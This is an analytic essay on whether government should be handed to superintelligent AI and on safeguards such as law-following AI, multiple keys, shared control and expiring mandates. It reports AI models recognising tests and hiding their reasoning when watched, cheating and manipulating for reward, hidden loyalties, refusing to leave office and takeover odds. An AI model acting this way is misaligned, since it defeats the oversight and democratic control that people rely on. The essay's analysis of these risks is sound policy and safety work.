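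In Alexander's example, the candidates in 2028 are JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. The AI is more intelligent than the others, can't lie and wants only to serve people. It knows when to defer to the public, and its policies are the closest to the reader's own. Alexander asks whether the reader would vote for it. He expects people to object that it must have a hidden flaw, and replies that an AI need not share human failings, just as a machine can cut a right angle far more exactly than any carpenter.

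If all of that were true, voting for Claude 10 would be reasonable, because it would hold office under laws others wrote and voters could replace it in 2032. But real voters would first have to find out whether it was true, during a campaign in which the candidate could out-argue everyone. They would also need to know that it would leave if it lost. If it refused, the armed AIs would have to remove it, and if they ran on the same model, they might accept its reasons for staying.

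Under the fifth proposal, "God", people would give up that power altogether. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander as saying that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". She thinks he prefers this proposal. She doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and she can't see what democracy would mean afterwards or when most of humanity would have consented. Her objection about democracy and consent applies much less to President Claude, who could take office only after a constitutional amendment and an election.

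### AIs that revise their own morals

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. Evolution gave humans limited compassion and honesty, whereas developers can train an AI for both. Speed matters because new technology might require good decisions sooner than any human institution could make them.

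These AIs would study moral questions and change their priorities when they found a good argument, rather than simply act on the values people hold today. One such question is how to compare populations of different sizes. Totalism ranks them by their total welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra happy life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a threshold.

Suppose one world has 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, and another has 10 people with a welfare of 50 each. Under totalism, the first world is better, by 1,000 to 500. Under a theory that subtracts a threshold of 5 from each person's welfare, the second is better, by 450 to −4,000. Philosophers haven't settled which theory is right. Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans who stayed in charge probably wouldn't find the answer, and might not act on it if an AI told them.

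If there are no moral truths, the AIs would seek a compromise between the theories people would hold after careful reflection. For example, if half of humanity would become totalists, totalism would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament of theories. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best possible world. Without a handover, the blogger expects that nobody would steer the world by any moral theory, and guesses that this would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise.

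These guesses imply that even a handover with a 2% chance of producing the best world, and otherwise worth nothing, would be better than keeping control. Someone who thinks a free society run by humans could achieve half the value of the best world would need the handover's chance of success to be above 50%. Neither calculation allows for outcomes worse than nothing, such as an AI that causes suffering on a vast scale.

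Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose a handover at such odds, however, or with current AI. The essay sets six conditions:

- There must be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming.
- They must be good at philosophy.
- They must be willing to revise their values.
- Their preferences must otherwise be stable, which those of current models are not.
- They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over.
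- They must have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company.

The first and third conditions are hard to combine. Tests might show that an AI has good values now, but an AI that revises its values could have different ones in fifty years. People would have to trust the way it reasons, and they couldn't judge that by whether they liked its conclusions, because this kind of handover is partly meant to reach conclusions that people would reject.

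### Who trains the ruler?

Bentham's Bulldog suggests, as one route to AI government, giving political rights to digital minds, meaning AIs with welfare of their own. They could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. The essay presents this as an extension of liberal principles, and excluding beings who can suffer would need a justification. But software, unlike people, can be copied at will. In a country with 250 million human voters, a company could create a majority by renting enough computers to run 300 million digital minds.

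Whoever trains the AIs could capture the state in the other proposals too. Anthropic trains Claude, so Americans who elected Claude 10 might also be giving power to whoever could retrain it. The company could deliberately give Claude a hidden loyalty. Developers could also sincerely mistake their own politics for fairness and unintentionally pass them on to the AI president, the AI soldiers and every citizen's AI delegate.

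Defenders of a handover could reply that human politicians also depend on donors and parties. Inspectors chosen by rival parties could examine the AI's training before an election, and a law could forbid the developer from changing the model during its term. That law would also prevent repairs, unless a court or a large majority in Congress could order an update. Giving them that power would be much better than leaving it with the company, but humans would then keep the final authority.

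Another possible reply is that a morally reflective AI might notice that its trainers had given it self-serving values and reject those values. But its trainers would still have decided where its reflection started and which kinds of argument it found persuasive.

### Human primacy

Dean Ball, a newsletter writer and OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes handing government to an AI, even one that would govern kindly. In a Harvard lecture, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he called it a "silent consensus" that humans will inevitably lose their primacy over world affairs, or that any other future with superintelligence is too hard to imagine. He says that nobody controls the world today, but that people collectively direct it more than anything else does.

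Ball bases this primacy on what people have at stake, not on their intelligence. Their lives can go better or worse, and they live with the results of their choices. A citizen keeps his standing even if his neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. He also argues that humans built their civilisation, including its morality and law, and he considers each generation a steward of that inheritance.

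Ball's point about standing is convincing when an AI wants to run someone's life for her. It is less decisive about government, because voters also make choices that their neighbours have to live with. It also doesn't clearly exclude machines, since digital minds might have lives that could go better or worse. His appeal to history is a stronger reason to exclude them, though he grants that AIs trained on the human record are heirs in some sense. Inheritance may explain why people want to keep directing their civilisation, but it doesn't clearly give them a right to do so, since kings once used it to justify their rule too.

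Ball admits he can't easily describe how people would stay in charge. He thinks most attempts rely on calling AI a mere tool, and he expects that description to stop being believable as AI improves.

### The dispute of November 2026

The disagreement became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, the week after Anthropic's shares began trading. In the Axios article *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority. She also mentioned an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

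The story contrasted this with remarks by rival executives, who hadn't named Anthropic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The story also quoted Alexandr Wang's post rejecting a handover of society to AI. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who held it thought the outcome was good.

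Mills listed several earlier remarks by Dario Amodei. In a February interview with the New York Times, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems could lead research groups and give orders to humans, and raised the possibility of an economy in which AIs decided what to reward. Mills also reported that Amodei had described many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

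Amodei replied the same day that he had never wanted people to surrender their free will to AI and that turning government over to it was a terrible idea. For thousands of years, he wrote, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it decides faster or better than democracy. He doubts the claim but thinks people should reject autocracy even if the claim is true. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also opposed any attempt by an AI company to seize power, including one meant to give that power to an AI.

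He distinguished government from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and his views on those tasks are mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In his view, they repeat slogans about human control without building their products any differently.

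Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Based on a 2025 interview, Parekh lists one of them, co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the Axios framing uncharitable and said that Amodei's reply matched his other public statements, but wondered what democratic control would mean in practice.

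Most of the quoted remarks are weak evidence of support for handing government to an AI. An AI that drives a car or runs a laboratory still works under laws that people make. The passage about AIs distributing resources is more relevant, but it was tentative. The claims about Anthropic's staff rest on unnamed sources. The only figure for the wider community is Teslo's own estimate, which Parekh repeats. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of AI safety people outside the AI companies support some kind of handover, and that the share is higher among core staff inside them. The estimate isn't based on a survey, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published it.

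### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz argues that opponents of a handover don't have a workable plan. If people build superintelligence, he thinks, every way of keeping humans in charge is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only alternative he knows of is not to build it. He suspects that most AI companies know the public doesn't want a handover, have no better idea, and talk about democracy in the hope that a solution will turn up.

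The instability comes from competition. Suppose two rival countries use equally good AI to run their defences, but one requires an official to approve each decision, which takes an hour, while the other can act in seconds. After a few narrow escapes, the first country will be tempted to approve decisions automatically. It might keep the official but leave him no time to do anything except approve. The forum post *Types of handoff to AIs* makes a related distinction between handing AIs our trust and handing them formal control. A government that had done only the first could truthfully say that humans still made all the decisions.

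Another proposal, from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is to use trusted AIs to monitor others and keep the misaligned ones too weak to threaten the world. He believes this would require limiting how fast AI improves, but he doesn't know how to set or enforce a limit. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam wants many companies and the public to have capable AI, so that people can use each other's systems as checks. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a serious risk of extinction. Mowshowitz and others who fear superintelligence think such models are coming.

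Mowshowitz's argument works well against a country that acts alone, but agreements between countries can change their competitive incentives. His own alternative, not building superintelligence, would also need an agreement, because a country that held back would worry about rivals that didn't. A ban on building it might be easier to enforce than a rule requiring human control, since inspectors can find a giant data centre more easily than they can tell whether officials think about decisions before approving them.

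### Can anyone verify that an AI is aligned?

Every serious case for a handover assumes that people can tell whether an AI is aligned. Current evidence suggests they can't yet do so reliably. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

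Testing can still catch a deceptive AI that recognises half of the tests. Suppose the AI behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and has a 5% chance of misbehaving in each of the others. If it recognises 100 tests out of 200, it has about a 0.6% chance of passing them all. If it recognises 198, the chance is about 90%. But the tests that matter most for a handover are the easiest to recognise, because nobody can convincingly simulate giving an AI command of a real army.

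Suppose a company found in internal tests that a new model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, and held the model back. Catching the fault before release would be a mildly encouraging sign about testing, but the fault itself would be discouraging about alignment, because people would expect a president, at a minimum, to stay within the limits of the office.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the difficulty comes from training itself. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he says nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He estimates that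 if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even.

This evidence is a strong reason not to hand power to current systems or their immediate successors, and Bentham's Bulldog would agree. But the evidence doesn't prove that alignment can never be verified. Researchers might learn to read a model's motives from its internal workings, which would give them evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it knows they are watching.

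### Could people take power back?

People would need less certainty before handing government to an AI if they could take power back when it governed badly. The proposals differ greatly in how easily people could do that. Voters could dismiss President Claude, and citizens could override their delegates. A godlike AI that chose its own direction might return power if people asked, but only if it agreed that it should.

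Trying an AI out for a few years, as Bentham's Bulldog recommends, would reveal incompetence and many kinds of bad judgement. It would be much less likely to reveal hidden aims, because an AI that had them would have strong reason to govern well while people could still remove it. People would therefore learn least from the trial about how the AI would govern once the handover was permanent and it no longer needed anyone's approval.

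The first handover might also be a partial one that citizens never debated or voted on. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that an AI company could hand its own decisions about research, safety and the release of new models to an AI before any government handed over anything. The company's directors could legally reverse this, but if the AI had designed its own successors for two years, the company might no longer employ anyone who knew how to do the work.

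### Are human rulers the greater danger?

Alexander's case depends heavily on how bad he expects human rule to be. He thinks fifty more years of political decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some kind of annihilation. He also argues that once AI can replace soldiers, defenders of freedom will have to stop every attempted takeover forever, because a dictator has to succeed only once.

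Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each year under human control brings a 0.5% chance that somebody uses AI to seize power permanently. The cumulative risk reaches 22% after 50 years and 39% after 100. If a handover to AI had a one-time 20% chance of going permanently wrong, it would be safer for anyone looking more than about 45 years ahead.

But people don't have to choose now. If they waited 20 years, they would run about a 10% risk of a human takeover. If research in that time cut the danger of a handover from 20% to 5%, the total risk would be about 14%, so waiting would be safer than handing over at once. The yearly risk of a takeover could also fall. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. Armed AIs that refused to take part in coups might lower it considerably, which is a reason to treat Kemalist AI as an alternative to the stronger proposals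 as well as a step towards them.

These calculations include only the risk of permanent tyranny or disaster, so a well-run country whose people can't change their government counts as a complete success.

### Does self-rule matter in itself?

Amodei wouldn't accept that as a success, since he thinks people should refuse to give up self-determination even for better decisions. On Alexander's service-provider view, self-rule matters mainly because of the government it produces. Bentham's Bulldog notes that on several plausible theories, a system's value depends only on the quality of its decisions, which might affect digital minds that outnumber humans by billions to one. Some who value human rule for its own sake have religious reasons. Mills quotes Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, telling Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

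In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objects instead that humanity has no single will for an AI to be aligned with. He thinks every group, and even every person, is a coalition of conflicting wills. If one power settled all their conflicts for good, some people would lose permanently, and they would be right to reject the settlement. An aligned AI might treat the losers better than any human government has, but in his view they would still have no prospect of ever winning, whereas people who lose an election can prepare for the next one.

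Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the resources near Earth and AIs decide what happens in distant parts of space. That would preserve self-rule for people who stayed near Earth, provided the AIs kept to the agreement after becoming far more powerful than humans.

A referendum would meet part of Teslo's objection about consent. Suppose 70% of adults voted for a permanent handover after a long and fair debate. The other 30% would have lost a vote, as people in democracies often do. But the grandchildren of everyone who voted would live under the same government without having voted on it, and unlike people born under an ordinary constitution, they could not change it.

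## What could keep a state with superintelligence democratic?

A country could use superintelligence in government without permanently handing over power, as long as voters, courts and parliament could still overrule the AI and anyone who commanded it. Proposals for protecting their ability to do so include making AI obey the law, dividing command over it, sharing control of it between countries, and limiting how long or how widely a government may use it.

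### AI that refuses illegal orders

O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that in high-stakes government work AI agents should be loyal to their bosses only within the law. They call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever its boss was unlikely to suffer for it. A government staffed by henchmen would lack the soldiers and officials whose refusals have stopped past coups. Law-following AI is meant to refuse illegal orders in their place.

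O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. Under US law, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and some states are immune from such claims. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a person, an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls their central innovation.

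Lawsuits are often a weak check on governments, so one proposal is to test whether AI agents obey the law before a government uses them in sensitive roles. Agents that scored too low would be kept out of those roles. Courts could also cancel orders that came from AI henchmen, and chip makers could design chips that run only certified agents.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes early tests of whether AI agents commit insider trading, fraud or copyright violations, and reports that telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes helps. Kolt expects this to work less well on a superintelligence, which might recognise the tests and break the law in ways people couldn't detect. It might also obey every law and still do harm, for example by finding tax loopholes too complicated for any legislator to understand.

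Kolt also worries about AI that enforces the law on everyone else. If it punished every minor offence, people could no longer use civil disobedience against unjust laws. But a state can have AI that follows the law without enforcing it on others. For example, an AI soldier can refuse to commit a crime without reporting other people's minor offences.

### When the lawmakers are the threat

If an order to arrest the opposition came with a legal opinion justifying it, the AI would have to decide whether to believe the opinion. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the AI use its own judgement, but it might reach a bizarre reading of the constitution and act on it. They find it more appealing for the AI to predict what a court would decide, ignoring the chance of bribed judges or a presidential pardon. However, many rules that bind a president never come before a court. O'Keefe and colleagues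 also leave open whether Congress could make the executive's AI reject the president's interpretation of the law.

Relying on courts creates another danger, because one judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every AI agent in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Suppose 20% of judges would approve a president's unlawful order. A president who could choose the judge would always get approval, but a majority of three randomly chosen judges would approve only about 10% of the time. If the president had appointed so many loyalists that 60% of judges would approve, the panel would approve about 65% of the time, making it a weaker safeguard than a single randomly chosen judge.

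Law-following AI gives even less protection against people who can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Stormtroopers surrounded the deputies, and the Communists were in prison or in hiding. German courts accepted the laws that followed, so an AI that obeyed the law as it predicted courts would apply it would have enforced those laws.

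AI could also help write the laws it has to obey. Kolt gives the example of an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules to make its own transactions easier. Requiring human legislators to approve such rules would help only if the legislators understood them.

### Rules from the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own rules on the abuse of power. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists a few things the model must never do, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such help, as human soldiers and officials might have done, even if Anthropic itself asks for it. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it fairly, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether they are acting openly.

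These rules cover some cases that law-following AI would miss, because Anthropic wants Claude to support checks and balances even where the law doesn't require them. They also give the model more discretion, so they carry some of the same risk as Scott Alexander's armed AIs loyal to democracy. Anthropic limits that risk by telling Claude to refuse to take part rather than resist correction or shutdown. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised military model could follow different rules.

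OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the December 2025 version, the company says that it won't allow people to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life, and that humanity should control how AI behaves.

Either company can rewrite its own document. Kolt notes that obeying the law isn't among Claude's absolute rules, and suggests that governments could require developers to steer their models more explicitly towards obeying it. He quotes Dario Amodei as saying that all AI constitutions could in principle begin with a shared "special section that takes precedence". A legislature could write that section, which would give the rules a democratic source.

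### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's limits on Claude led to a legal fight with the US government. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That September the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which stopped military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

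The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument. Voters choose the government that commands the army, and nobody elected Anthropic. If the army depends on Claude, a company that can make the model refuse a lawful mission has a veto over defence policy. Commanders also need to know that their software will work in a war. A company with worse motives than Anthropic's could use the same power to help a foreign government or a domestic faction.

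Anthropic can reply that it did not hide its limits, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Declining some work does not put a company in command of the army. Allowing "all lawful uses" also protects citizens only as well as the law does, and much surveillance law was written before AI could analyse everyone's data at once. For example, US agencies have bought people's location data from brokers without a warrant.

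The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful, finding that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block military tasks, and that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

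On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that letting the ruling stand would put US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

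The judges are deciding what procurement law and the constitution allow, not who should set the limits on military AI. Congress could settle much of that question by banning the two uses itself, so that the limits come from elected lawmakers and apply to every supplier. Without such a law, developers' rules are a weak safeguard against a determined government, which can drop suppliers that refuse its orders and keep the rest.

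### Several keys

A state could also require several people to approve its most dangerous orders. Suppose a country's armed robots will act against its citizens only if the president, the speaker of parliament and the chief justice each enter a key. Assume each has a 10% chance, over ten years, of being willing to use the robots for a coup, and would wrongly block 5% of lawful orders in an emergency. If the three decide independently, the chance of a coup and the chance of blocking a lawful order both depend on how many keys an order needs.

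| Keys needed | Chance that enough key-holders would support a coup | Lawful orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The president's alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three keys stops a president who acts alone, but it also blocks about one in seven lawful orders. Requiring only two would block far fewer, but it would let two officials take power against the third's wishes.

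Neither rule stops three people who collude. If there is a 20% chance that one faction controls all three offices, and a 10% chance that such a faction would attempt a coup, the risk with three keys rises from 0.1% to about 2%. The robots would carry out the order because it would have every required approval.

People who share control of weapons or armies have sometimes checked each other and sometimes colluded. According to a well-known account of the Cuban missile crisis, some details of which historians dispute, three officers on a Soviet submarine had to agree before it fired a nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In Rome in 43 BC, Mark Antony, Lepidus and Octavian each commanded an army that could have checked the others, but they made a deal, got legal authority to rule together and had their enemies killed. Octavian later pushed Lepidus aside, defeated Antony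 and ruled alone.

Collusion would be harder if the key-holders came from rival parties or took office at different times. A country could also give one key to a jury of citizens chosen at random on the day, so that nobody could bribe them in advance. A jury would be slow, but a government can usually wait a few hours before sending robots against its own people.

Keys don't help if the AI itself is disloyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report on AI-enabled coups therefore recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers. But Kolt warns that apparently separate agents may run on the same few underlying models. If copies of one model drafted a surveillance law and advised the judge reviewing it, the advice could repeat the mistaken reasoning behind the law.

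Parliaments and courts would also need AI of their own. If a ministry's superintelligence produced a 10,000-page defence plan, a parliamentary committee with only human staff could hardly question it. An equally capable AI might find a page that gave the president control of the police, provided the committee's AI came from a different supplier and the ministry couldn't switch it off. Some US federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions, and a Brazilian city has used it to write a law. These examples show that courts and legislatures can adopt AI, but not that it helps them restrain a government.

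### Control shared between countries

Dividing power inside one country does little for people elsewhere if that country alone has superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to disarm other countries and stop them from building rival systems, and it would be up to the project whether to give power back.

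Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to come to rule with superintelligence, because the company's own government could seize control of it. A company that did rule would do it badly, since its AI would answer to a chief executive or a few large shareholders. An AI project run by one government would have more legitimacy, but it could become a dictatorship if that government did. Forethought prefers a project run by several democracies, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.

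The coalition would leave out authoritarian states, although they would get large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. The paper predicts that the United States would never accept a global democracy. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Its most debatable argument is that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from a coalition of hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. That is a reasonable way to measure how many moral views a government might consider, but a coalition of 800 million people would still leave about nine in ten people without a vote on a government that could control their lives.

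Forethought would give each member country a fixed share of the votes, partly because AI might make it possible to create new citizens very quickly. Suppose one country has 300 million people and another has 200 million. If every person had a vote and the smaller country added 200 million digital citizens, its share of the votes would rise from 40% to 57%. With fixed shares, the larger country would keep 60% of the votes despite having only 43% of the combined population. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could become very unfair over time.

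It would also make the first arrangement temporary and require members to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Intelsat's example is encouraging, because the United States began with about 61% of the votes in 1964 and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. But Intelsat ran communications satellites and couldn't have forced its members to accept its terms. A majority that controlled a superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate.

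The plan's main weakness is that it doesn't include a right to leave. Britain could leave the European Union because it kept its own army, courts and tax system. A country that left an AI coalition without a copy of the AI would still be powerless against the members that had it. If it took a copy, it could start the arms race the coalition was meant to prevent. The coalition could give each of several members the power to shut the AI down, so that no majority could use it against the rest. But one hostile member could then threaten to shut down services everyone depended on.

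Sharing control also weakens an outside check. Forethought notes that other countries might restrain a single-government project by threatening war or cutting off its supply of chip-making parts. A coalition that contained the whole chip industry would be much harder to threaten, so its internal limits would matter more. Forethought holds these views weakly and offers them as points to consider in a world-government scenario, not as an overall case for the plan.

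### Powers that expire

One of Rost's conditions for a limited AI authority is a time limit. When the limit is reached, the AI loses its authority unless its supporters win a vote to keep it, so its opponents don't have to win a vote to remove it. This could prevent a temporary emergency power from becoming permanent by neglect.

Britain uses this method on its army. Since 1689 the law has required Parliament's consent to keep a standing army in peacetime, and Parliament still passes a new Armed Forces Act every five years. Renewal can become a habit, but it isn't certain. The US Congress repeatedly extended several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act after 2001, then let three of them lapse in March 2020.

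A superintelligence that ran the tax system would be harder to give up than a surveillance power, because officials might forget how to do the work. A country could guard against this by running some tax offices without the AI every year. That would raise less money, but it would keep officials in practice and show voters what they would lose by ending the AI's mandate.

Hardware could also enforce expiry. The certified chips that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss could require a new licence each year, so that an AI without one would stop running. But whoever issued the licences would be a target for anyone planning a coup, and a superintelligence might find a way around the chips or persuade people to renew its licence.

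### Slowing down or not building it

Not building superintelligence would prevent a ruler from misusing it and the AI from misusing its own power. Developing it more slowly could give courts and legislatures time to learn how to supervise each new system. But waiting would delay whatever good the AI could do, such as curing diseases, and that help would come too late for people who died in the meantime.

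The usual objection is that rivals may not comply. If a democracy stopped while a dictatorship continued, the dictatorship might get the only superintelligence. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement with inspections, because each side would have reason to fear the other winning the race. Forethought notes that countries outside a leading project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack its data centres.

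Past arms agreements have had mixed results. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty that did have inspections.

An AI agreement would be easier to enforce if cheating took longer. Suppose a secret project needs two years and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it every six months. They would have about a 94% chance of finding it before it finished. If better methods cut the project to six months, the chance would fall to 50%. A pause would also become harder to enforce if researchers learned to build superintelligence with fewer chips. Countries could lower the treaty's limit on computing power, but inspectors would then have to check more ordinary businesses.

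### What was in force by late 2026

Governments and companies had adopted a few related measures by late 2026, but most of the stronger safeguards were still proposals.

| Safeguard | Adopted | Still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules | Legal duties for AI agents, and tests of whether they obey the law before governments use them |
| Divided command | A 2023 Pentagon directive requiring three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons | Keys held by different branches of government, and independent AI for courts and parliaments |
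| Shared control | A 2024 statement by the US and Chinese presidents that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | A superintelligence project run by several democracies |
| Limits in time and scope | EU bans on a few uses of AI, such as social scoring | Expiring mandates for governing AIs, and bans on superintelligence such as the Sanders and Casar bill |

California has also passed a law requiring large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. Kolt notes that both laws cover AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Requiring developers to address that risk is much less demanding than requiring AI agents to follow the law.

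The adopted measures are weakest where a coup would be most dangerous. All three officials in the Pentagon directive answer to the same president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. No inspectors verify compliance with the US and Chinese presidents' statement, and the EU's AI law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.
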